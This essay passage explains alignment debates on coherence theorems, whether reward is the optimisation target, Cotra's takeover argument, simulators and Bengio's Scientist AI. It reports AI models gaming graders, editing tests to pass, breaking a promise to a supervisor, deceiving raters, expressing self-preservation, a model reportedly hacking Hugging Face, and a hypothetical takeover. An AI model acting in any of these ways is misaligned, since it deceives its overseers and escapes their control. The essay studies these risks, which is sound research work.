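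### A couple in a parked car

The most substantial reply was Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that any behaviour could belong to a consistent system, but thought this told us very little about which behaviour to expect. An argument can give us reason to think some behaviour is much more likely without ruling out the rest.

She also argued that what happens inside a system matters as well as its behaviour. Imagine two cars parked in two driveways, with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying a chat. The second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From the street the cars look identical, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agree. In the same way, a system might have conflicting preferences inside it even if an outsider can construct a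 utility function that fits everything it does.

Her more realistic case is a program that buys a gym membership for its owner:

1. It agrees to pay $5 a week for ordinary membership.
2. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes.
3. It accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings.

The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership whose only extra is classes held when the owner can't go. The program may simply prefer agreeing to things, and this outcome satisfies that preference. But if it has something like a preference for better memberships and another for saving money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and a rival program that doesn't waste money may replace it.

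A summary by AI Impacts, written mainly by Grace, lists several conditions for an inconsistent system to make itself consistent. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, and be able to alter its own preferences. The prospect of losing must also motivate it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing money is fine, since every step that led there was an improvement.

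Grace then guessed that, after such repairs, a system that had valued a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve. It would be much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding a dolphin. The repaired system would resemble the old one but waste less, so it would push harder towards the same outcomes. Similarly, a company gets more done if it sticks to one plan than if it keeps changing its chief executive and its plans with them.

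She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. It has not been strong enough to make people consistent, and she cites the Allais paradox as an example. In this pair of choices, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. If u is a person's utility function and u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Plenty of people stick to both choices even after someone explains the inconsistency.

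### Was it just about the word?

Grace asked this question too. She wrote Shah's sense as "goal-directed" with "Rohin" in subscript, meaning roughly behavior that looks goal-directed to an ordinary observer, such as acting similarly across situations and accumulating resources. She wasn't sure she liked this usage, because "goal-directed" could also mean just pursuing goals in the most basic sense. Her subscript serves the same purpose as one of Chalmers's numbered terms.

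She concluded that the dispute was not merely verbal, because the two sides drew different conclusions about danger. On either meaning of "goal-directed", the theorem doesn't show that a system that chooses consistently is dangerous. If the term covers every possible behaviour, consistent choice does imply goal-directedness, but goal-directedness doesn't imply danger, since it includes harmless behaviour such as lying on the floor and twitching. If the term covers only behaviour that might be dangerous, the theorem doesn't show that consistent choice implies goal-directedness.

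Grace was right about that gap, but she and Shah disagreed less than their titles suggest. In the comments under her post, Shah explained that he objected to the idea that being very intelligent forces a system to care about anything. He had never objected to applying the argument to a system that already cares about things. He doubted that GPT-3 cared about anything, and thought a superhuman expert system might not either.

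Grace then divided the route to danger into smaller steps. A system might have no goals, weak goals (as when various urges pull it in different directions) or strong goals. She had always taken coherence arguments to be about the step from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah had been criticizing their use for the step from no goals to weak ones. He agreed that the argument made sense for Grace's step, but neither of them knew how strong the effect was.

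Another word, "imply", caused part of the trouble. It was originally in Shah's title, as the title of Fernandez's reply still shows. A commenter suggested "entail" because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make likely", whereas Shah meant logical proof. The post now uses "entail".

Ngo complained that nobody had explained what it *means* for a real system to be a consistent expected-utility maximiser. Grace had appealed to inner preferences, but she explained these in a footnote as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is a description of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. Someone could prove theorems about health points, which are clearly related to health, but a surgeon who tried to design "the liver with the most health points" would not learn much about livers.

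The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems would be wonderful for doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that they would help with triage, but not that they would help with livers. So utility may help predict which trades a system will accept but be little help in building the system or working out what its training has put inside it.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

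The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) attacked step 1 of the risk argument, which depends on the claim that a system will risk pursuing dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected-utility theory. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argued that none of the results usually cited for this claim shows it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has no premise about dominated strategies. Some betting arguments do, but they restrict a system's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, concerns dominated strategies but assumes that the system's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which overlooked completeness.

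Thornley argues that completeness isn't trivial, even though a system always has to do something, because a chooser may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. She probably doesn't, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

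No utility function fits her preferences. She prefers neither the egg nor the album, so the two would need equal scores. For the same reason, the album would need the same score as the egg with a dollar. The egg would then score the same with or without the dollar, but she prefers to have the dollar.

A trader could try to exploit this by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer them to it. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She never loses money this way, even though she still has no utility function.

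Thornley showed that this rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan backwards from the end. One commenter objected that real agents don't know which trades are coming. Thornley had already answered that a loss caused by ignorance is no evidence that the preferences are at fault.

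Shah held that every system maximises some utility function, and Thornley held that a system with gaps in its preferences maximises none. Both are correct, because they were scoring different things. Shah meant that someone can always find a score for the system's whole history, while Thornley meant that no score fits the system's preferences between eggs, albums and dollars.

Shah objected to the title. He offered a short theorem of his own, which says that if nobody can lead a system round a circle of swaps and collect a payment at each one, then the preferences it will pay to act on don't run in circles. Thornley accepted the proof and said people could call it a coherence theorem, but replied that it shows only that those preferences don't run in circles, not that the system maximises expected utility. Another critic thought the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a stronger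 case against completeness. The dispute over the term "coherence theorem" was almost entirely verbal. Shah and Thornley agreed on the point that matters for AI, which is that anyone predicting danger must give some further reason to expect goal-directed behaviour.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as requirements of rationality but, as Thornley points out, its arguments for the other three assume one of them, completeness. Engineers may also build systems that don't meet the requirements of rationality. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales argues that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it maximises expected utility, though he thinks the way this inference fails helps us see how to model such systems.

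### Training as the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter under Shah's post complained that the objection missed how the argument works. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning usually scores a system on later results, so a path that goes round in circles gets a poor score and training removes it. Evolution did much the same to animals. A system could in principle prefer one exact history of pointless trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter thought this explained why "Huggingface went through in practice". In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

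Another reader answered that the argument has two parts, that outcomes matter to the system and that a highly competent system to which outcomes matter will do alarming things. Shah had insisted only that the first part needs its own defence. The commenter had just given one, about how people train AI systems, and the reader thought it was perfectly good. The reader also expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but stressed that no theorem guarantees this and that the lack of a guarantee might be useful to anyone trying to make AI safe.

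The hack fits the argument from training. Soares would call this kind of behaviour wanting in the behaviourist sense, because the model reached a result despite obstacles. But the hack is hardly evidence that the model's preferences were complete or free of cycles, and learning that they lacked these properties wouldn't reassure anyone worried about the next hack.

Developers can also train for things other than outcomes. A forum post from May 2026 described a trading program that does what a ruthless profit-maximiser would do whenever that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This program also maximises a utility function, which depends partly on its actions. The post's author thought this might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but not out of the question. Legal violations are also harder to detect than losses, so the program would get worse feedback about the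 law than about money. Experiments are needed to find out how well this works in a very capable system, and money-pump arguments are irrelevant to that question.

### The argument without "goal-directed"

We also have to drop "expected-utility maximiser", because it meant "a system whose history someone can describe as maximising a score" in step 3 and "a system that pushes the world towards a high score" in step 4. Without either term, the argument divides into four claims.

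| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Someone can write down a score that the system's whole history maximises | Trivially true of everything, including a rock |
| The system cares, at least weakly, about how the world turns out | Facts about its training, its design or the people who chose it |
| If it cares inconsistently, it will tend to become more consistent and more effective | Grace's pressures, of unknown strength |
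| If it effectively pursues results that more resources would improve, it will tend to acquire them | Omohundro's argument, for systems able to take such actions |

Capability alone does not get us from the top row to the next one down, as the argument assumed. Thornley's objection weakens the argument further, since a system can avoid obvious losses and still not fit the theory. The version that still holds is conditional, and much of it is about training.

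Shah's objection should have made anyone who thought the theorem made disaster nearly certain much less confident. But he doubted that many people's estimates rested on the theorem, and didn't think his objection should change those estimates much. He had always thought people were fairly likely to build goal-directed systems. By the time of a later review he thought it even more likely, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks had begun to seem a more plausible route to powerful AI.

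## Did the words "agent" and "reward" carry conclusions over from reinforcement learning?

By the end of the coherence debate, the case for expecting goal-directed systems rested largely on how developers train them. Alignment writers describe that training in the terms of reinforcement learning, where an "agent" learns to "maximise reward". Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, came to think that people had read predictions about future AI into these words without noticing that the predictions needed evidence.

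### What the reward does

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* keeps the old vocabulary for chatbots: the 2026 text calls the language model the agent and says that the environment produces the reward. In practice, training goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a question and produces an answer, partly at random.
2. A grader, which may be a person or a program, gives the answer a numerical reward.
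3. The training procedure works out how to change each of the model's internal settings to make that answer more likely. It then changes them by an amount proportional to the reward.
4. The procedure repeats this with many more questions.

Suppose a tiny model has one setting, w, and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 the probability is 50%. If the model answers correctly and gets a reward of 1, the simplest version of the procedure adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to w, which raises the probability to 62%. A second correct answer raises it to 71%. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and leaves w unchanged, though most real procedures would make that answer less likely.

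The model's only input was the question, and the training procedure used the reward to change the weights w. This arithmetic works whether or not the model has any representation of reward.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which training searches for the settings that maximise the average reward over questions and answers. So "the agent maximises reward" can mean that training searches for settings that score well, which is true by design. It can also mean that the finished model chooses its actions in order to get reward, which is a prediction about what training will produce.

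The prediction can fail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right, seeking the coin and seeking the reward all earned the same score.

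### Turner's "cognition-updater"

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the prediction is probably wrong. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer would choose the pleasant brain signal that pizza normally causes over eating the pizza.

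He then replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater", which he thought described what reward does. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as spotting rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot works out what the button does. It would need some reason to want an update that makes the preceding behaviour more common, but calling the update "reward" makes it seem obvious that the robot will want to press the button. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

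The obvious objection is that training selects systems that get high reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as running right did in the coin game. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people mostly don't organise their lives around doing so. Theorems also guarantee that certain learning methods end up with the highest-reward behaviour, but Turner thought their conditions could not realistically be met, since a robot that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon destroy itself.

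Turner acknowledged that a system could come to care about reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", the update will strengthen that thought as well. He expected such motives to be secondary and noted that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, reports that Gwern disagreed and thought reward was the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. The dispute is partly about which methods people mean. Some programs predict the reward that each plan would bring and pick the plan with the highest prediction, so they are built to pursue predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, like the one that changed w. The remaining question is what programs trained by those methods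 learn to pursue.

Even if Turner was right about motives, the robot might still seize the button. His collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out in a footnote that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop people from changing its values. The safety problem is then much the same, even though the robot doesn't want reward.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

Two years later Turner extended the complaint to much of the field's vocabulary. *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) lists about two dozen suspect terms, including "optimal", "utility", "power-seeking", "inner goal", "attention mechanism" and even "learning". "Reward" suggests something the system likes. "AIs are incentivized to" reverses cause and effect, in his view, because reward shapes the AI and the AI may never aim at reward. "Agents" implies volition, when often people know only that the system was trained with reinforcement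 learning.

If Sutton and Barto had used the engineers' word "controller" instead of "agent", people would have had to write "controllers will resist being switched off", which sounds like a claim that needs an argument.

Turner took this complaint from McDermott (1976), whose *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* made fun of AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Naming a routine after its purpose is safe when the programmer knows how to achieve that purpose. But if a researcher who is still trying to find out what understanding is calls his program's main loop UNDERSTAND, he has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is the person most likely to be misled.

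McDermott's test was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The researcher could also choose a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. If his theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks, people can then debate that claim. Yudkowsky passed on another version of the test in *Truly Part of You*. A program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" seems to contain knowledge about happiness, but if we rename "state of mind" to G1073, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073.

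"Cognition-updater" doesn't entirely pass this test either. It suggests that the updates change thoughts about the task, which is part of what Turner was trying to establish. "The number that scales the update" would be plainer. That phrase doesn't imply that the system will or won't pursue the number, so Turner's prediction needs evidence as much as the one he attacked.

*Dreams of AI alignment* also made the stronger claim that arguments for AI accident risk depend largely on "subtle word games". (Accident risk is the danger from AI systems doing what nobody intended, as opposed to people misusing them.) The essay doesn't analyze any of these arguments to show this. When a reader pointed this out, Turner said he had been mentioning another belief of his and hadn't meant the essay to support it.

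### Bad words or bad arguments?

The reader, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, agreed with the milder complaint. He thought most of the relevant people already accepted that the terms were suggestive and that this was bad. But he denied that the arguments he considered well made depended on the terms. He also found many other arguments for accident risk poor, because of sloppy reasoning or bad predictions about how AI would behave, problems that better words wouldn't fix.

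Another commenter proposed "policing arguments rather than language". By "expectation" he meant an average weighted by probability, and he didn't want to keep proving that he wasn't attributing an inner life to a computer. He could also say, without being confused, that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to maximise reward. He argued that if someone uses a loaded word to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic should be able to spell out what the word means and point to the step that fails. Until a critic does that, he thought it better to assume that the speaker knows what the word means.

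This is close to Chalmers's method, and it's hard to disagree with as a rule for judging arguments. Turner replied that he mostly did follow it. He had noticed words he thought were bad, talked to the people using them, and found reasoning errors that mirrored the words before concluding that those people were confused. He added that the language misleads some newcomers even if experts can handle it, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to these word games.

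The account of those 3,000 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work, is some of the most direct testimony that loose words did damage. The conversations are weaker evidence, because Turner didn't describe them in enough detail to check whether the word caused the mistake. Someone who already believes that trained systems pursue reward will naturally say "the agent wants reward", and would still believe it after switching to "cognition-updater". One reader asked Turner for concrete examples in which a substantial part of the case for risk was a word game. Turner's best example is probably still the one from 2022, the step from "training selects for reward" to "the system wants reward".

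A commenter also objected from the other direction, warning that precise substitutes for these words can discard what people were trying to understand. We could replace the debate about tools and agents with the question of whether developers trained a system by reinforcement learning. The answer would be clear, but it wouldn't tell us what people were worried about, because such training could produce both a thermostat's controller and a scheming strategist.

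### Cotra's argument, line by line

The test case in the exchange was the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, with people rating the results. She thought an AI takeover was more likely than not, assuming that the company races ahead, that this method can produce extremely capable AI, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

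The table gives a shortened version of her argument, first in the usual vocabulary and then without "reward", "maximise" or "incentivise".

| With the words | Without them | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pushes Alex to maximise reward | The procedure makes behaviour that scored well more common | How the procedure works |
| Deceit sometimes earns more reward than honesty | Raters sometimes score a false answer above a true one | Facts about raters |
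| So Alex is incentivised to deceive people when it pays | So Alex comes to predict what raters will score highly, and chooses its behaviour accordingly | A guess about which high-scoring habits training will produce |
| Once people lose their grip, seizing control maximises reward | Once Alex is powerful enough, controlling the scores would secure higher ones than serving people | Facts about what Alex could do |
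| So Alex tries to take over | So Alex tries to take over, if it chooses actions by their effect on scores long into the future | The third line, and a guess about how far ahead Alex looks |

Greenblatt said Cotra's argument would be no weaker if she replaced "reward" with a neutral phrase for whatever led to reinforcement while the system learned from its own attempts. Someone else in the thread thought Cotra relied heavily on the word, and that without it she had less reason to favour one guess about Alex's long-term goals over others.

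They differ in the third line. In the left-hand column, it seems to follow from the first two, because a system that maximises reward will deceive when deceit increases its reward. In the middle column it doesn't follow, because Alex might instead learn a collection of narrow habits, such as flattering people about their politics while staying honest about arithmetic.

But Cotra had a reason for the third line that doesn't depend on the word. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun, it will score better by hiding this. Raters in any period have some mistaken beliefs, and a model that works out what they believe can do well in all these cases, including ones it hasn't met before, while an honest model will lose points in each. If the company hires more careful raters, Alex can still use this strategy by adapting to them.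 This makes the third line plausible, though it doesn't rule out the collection of habits.

The last line needs more support. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the *current* episode, meaning the present attempt at a task. Such a system gains nothing from a plan that brings reward only after that episode. But Cotra also argued that most motives Alex might have other than reward would lead it to seize control, for the sake of freedom and resources. That is Omohundro's argument again, and it also requires Alex to care about the long run.

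Greenblatt was right that the argument still holds after the substitution, but a reader who sees only the left-hand column will probably be too confident in it. He saw a different weakness in the argument, because he thought very basic precautions might defeat this particular threat, such as training another copy of the model to spot actions that people had labelled as bad.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

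In 2022 and 2024 the third line was mostly guesswork. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research have since tested something close to it.

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically when users and grader want the same thing. So Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. If the first copy uses the style its grader rewards 90% of the time, and the second copy uses that same style 20% of the time, the gap is 70 points in the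 grader's favour.

The researchers set the grader against an opponent because earlier documents had mentioned only one party's preference. Models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please users.

To check the method, they trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test settings.

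They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences influenced the model more in the late snapshots than in the early ones, no matter whose preferences they conflicted with. The differences in influence between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

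In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
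|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks where it learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice in short programs, the trained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

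This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, at least in short coding tasks. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, and the fake documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings that don't depend on fake documents. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

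None of these experiments is Turner's test. The o3 snapshot that broke its promise still finished the task, and it was never offered a high score for doing nothing. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any sensitivity to what the grader rewards, whether the model values approval for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A model could therefore be very reward-seeking in their sense without being a reward optimizer in Turner's. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, though they still do so somewhat incoherently.

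Turner has since given up one of his arguments, which assumed that a system would learn to care about its tasks before it had any idea of reward. A language model's training text already describes rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Its first attempts may therefore include thoughts about what the grader will reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

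Reinforcement learning does not produce reward-maximisers by definition, and the word "reward" probably helped mislead the people who said it did. Some of what they feared is happening anyway. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought it quite trustworthy.

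## Is a language model a tool, an agent or neither?

Before reinforcement learning, a model such as o3 is a network that has only learned to predict text. When such networks became good at conversation in the early 2020s, people argued about whether they were tools, agents or something new. The question was confusing partly because "language model" can mean the trained network, the character it produces in a conversation, or a larger system in which software repeatedly calls the network and acts on its output.

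### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose Tom wants to fly from Leeds to Lisbon on Friday for less than £150.

The *network* takes in a sequence of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. After "The cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday leaves at", it might give "7" a probability of 0.3 and "10" 0.2. To produce a whole sentence, a simple program repeatedly draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and no step in the calculation depends on whether the traveller reaches Lisbon.

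The *character* appears when developers put a description of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant before Tom's message. The model continues the text with what such an assistant would be likely to write, so Tom reads "I'd take the 7 a.m. flight, since you're trying to save money." The character seems to care about Tom's budget, but it can only produce text, so Tom has to buy the ticket himself.

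The *scaffolded system* can buy Tom's plane ticket. The scaffold is software that runs the network repeatedly and treats some of its output as commands. When the output contains a search, the scaffold looks up flights on the airline's website, adds the results to the text and runs the network again. If the flight sells out, the scaffold adds the error message to the text too, and the network will probably continue with a search for another flight. This repeats until Tom has a ticket, perhaps after he has approved the payment.

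| Sense of "agent" | Network | Character | Scaffolded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI textbook's | Only if text counts as surroundings and probabilities as actions | Yes, if messages count as actions | Yes, it reads web pages and books seats |
| Economist's | Only as a way of describing its output | People can describe it as preferring cheap flights | Yes, it chooses between flights |
| Lawyer's | No, it represents nobody | No, it only gives advice | It does an agent's job for Tom, but it isn't a person |
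| Reinforcement learning's | Yes, while developers train it on rewards | No, it is a product of the training | No, the scaffold counts as environment |
| Philosopher's | No, it has no intentions about Tom's trip | Only if playing someone with intentions is enough | Disputed for the same reason |

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the network the "agent", although it is the part least like an agent in the everyday sense, such as a travel agent. In Karnofsky's vocabulary, the character that lists flights for Tom is roughly a tool, and the system that books the best flight is an agent, although the same network runs in both.

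### What janus thought was wrong with the old words

The pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. According to a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that networks like GPT-3 are not agents, genies or oracles. The essay was about networks that had learned only to predict text.

Developers would train an oracle to give true answers, but they trained GPT-3 to predict text that people had written, including fiction and mistakes. The most likely continuation may be a wrong answer if the text so far looks like a weak student's exam paper, or another question if it looks like a list of questions.

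Janus argued that GPT-3 wasn't a tool either, because nobody had built it for a specific task. Karnofsky defined a tool differently, as a system that displays options without carrying them out, and such a system could be completely general. GPT-3 fits that description fairly well. It executes nothing, it learned from a fixed data set, and it doesn't choose its output to increase some overall quantity. But it continues text rather than honestly reporting the results of a calculation.

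"Agent" fitted badly because the same network writes all the characters in a story. Given a scene with a smuggler and a customs officer, it will write the smuggler's careful plan and then the officer's discovery of it. If the scene ends, the smuggler disappears, and nothing in the network acts to keep him in the story. Soon after GPT-3 came out, Chalmers had similarly compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

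So janus called the network a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*, comparing the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so we don't judge the laws by either student's result. Similarly, a bad answer under one prompt shows little about what the network could produce under another.

Some people thought the network was an agent with the single aim of predicting text. janus replied that such an agent would be expected to make text easier to predict and to avoid being switched off. Training rewards neither behavior. If the training text contains "The flight to Lisbon", for example, the network is given "The flight to", and its settings are then changed to make "Lisbon" more probable. The network's own predictions never become part of the training text, so training can't strengthen a habit of making later text easier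 to predict.

This is a good argument about what training rewards. It doesn't prove what is inside the trained network, so janus made the claim conditional on the network having learned what its training objective describes.

### Role-play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea into a way of talking about chatbots. They applied ordinary words such as "believes" and "deceives" to the character a chatbot plays, so that they could keep those words without suggesting that the chatbot is a person. They still called a chatbot a "dialogue agent", but noted that in AI "agent" commonly means software that observes its surroundings and acts on them in a loop. They wrote that a dialogue agent acts, "but it doesn't act *for itself*".

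"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot to an improvising performer, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper's example is the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the person guessing gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A developer can easily change this by letting the chatbot record an object in hidden notes, but the commitment then comes from the scaffold, the software around the model.

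Shanahan and colleagues also used the idea to distinguish kinds of falsehood. A chatbot whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the champions. If people generate the reply many times and keep getting "France", the chatbot is playing an honest character with outdated information. If the answers vary widely, it is making them up. People can look for deception by comparing conversations, because a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each buyer already knew.

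They thought role-play could still do harm. Stories about AIs that attack people to save themselves are common in the training text, so a chatbot may well play that part. If it can send email or use a bank account, the victim loses real money, whoever the chatbot was pretending to be. They thought the distinction between playing a character who acts for himself and really acting for oneself then starts to look "a little moot".

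### When training fixes the part

Shanahan and colleagues' account concerned networks trained only to predict text. They said it was unclear how well the account would survive further training, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might begin to break down. Companies had already given their assistants a lot of further training, so it is least clear that the account fits the systems most people use.

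Such training doesn't always make the character safer. Shanahan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which some kinds of training on human feedback made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, argues that companies train assistants to please people, which gives the assistants a stake in the effects of their answers and encourages flattery. LawZero also cites an Anthropic finding that training a model on text that mentions bad behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way.

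Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can produce a fairly stable tendency, in that case to favour whatever the grader prefers. But the model's actions still depended on what it believed the grader preferred.

We can restate the dispute without the word "role-play" by asking how much of a model's behaviour a new prompt can change. If a few sentences turn Tom's thrifty assistant into one that pushes first-class seats, its concern for his money came mostly from the prompt. If it keeps favouring the same results across many tasks and prompts, training has built the preference into the network, and calling it a role doesn't change what we should expect the model to do. There is no sharp boundary between these cases. janus's distinction is clearest for a network trained only to predict text, and each further round of training can make the distinction less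 useful.

### A predictor built to stay a predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to base safe AI on prediction without aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't try to change anything. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

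They say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world (which they call affordances) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but "non-agentic", meaning that it has very few affordances and no goal-directedness.

Their "goal-directedness" is about how a system works inside. A system has it if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that estimates whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no preference if it simply fits the data, but it has one if its programmer penalizes mistakes about dogs twice as heavily. "Non-agentic" therefore rules out any preference about results, not only long-term plans. The design also excludes memory from one question to the next. A non-agentic system can still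 predict what agents will do and influence the people who read its predictions.

The 2025 design has two main parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 as much weight. An *inference machine* then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

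Suppose a booking agent is about to pay an unfamiliar website for Tom's ticket. The website may be an honest shop, or it may steal from its customers. Both theories explain the evidence equally well, but the second takes three more bits to state, so it gets an eighth of the weight of the first. If they are the only theories, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If Tom has a 1% chance of losing his money under the first theory and a 60% chance under the second, his overall chance of losing it is 8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 60%, or about 7.6%. A system that used only the best theory would have estimated 1%.

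Real questions involve too many theories to list, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average over them. It can train on cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields and had yet to show that the methods scale.

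### Separating facts from claims

An ordinary language model learns what people write, whether or not it is true. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would tend to repeat them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, proposes rewriting the training data to record who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system then estimates separately whether the Earth is flat. The data can state direct measurements and proved theorems as plain facts.

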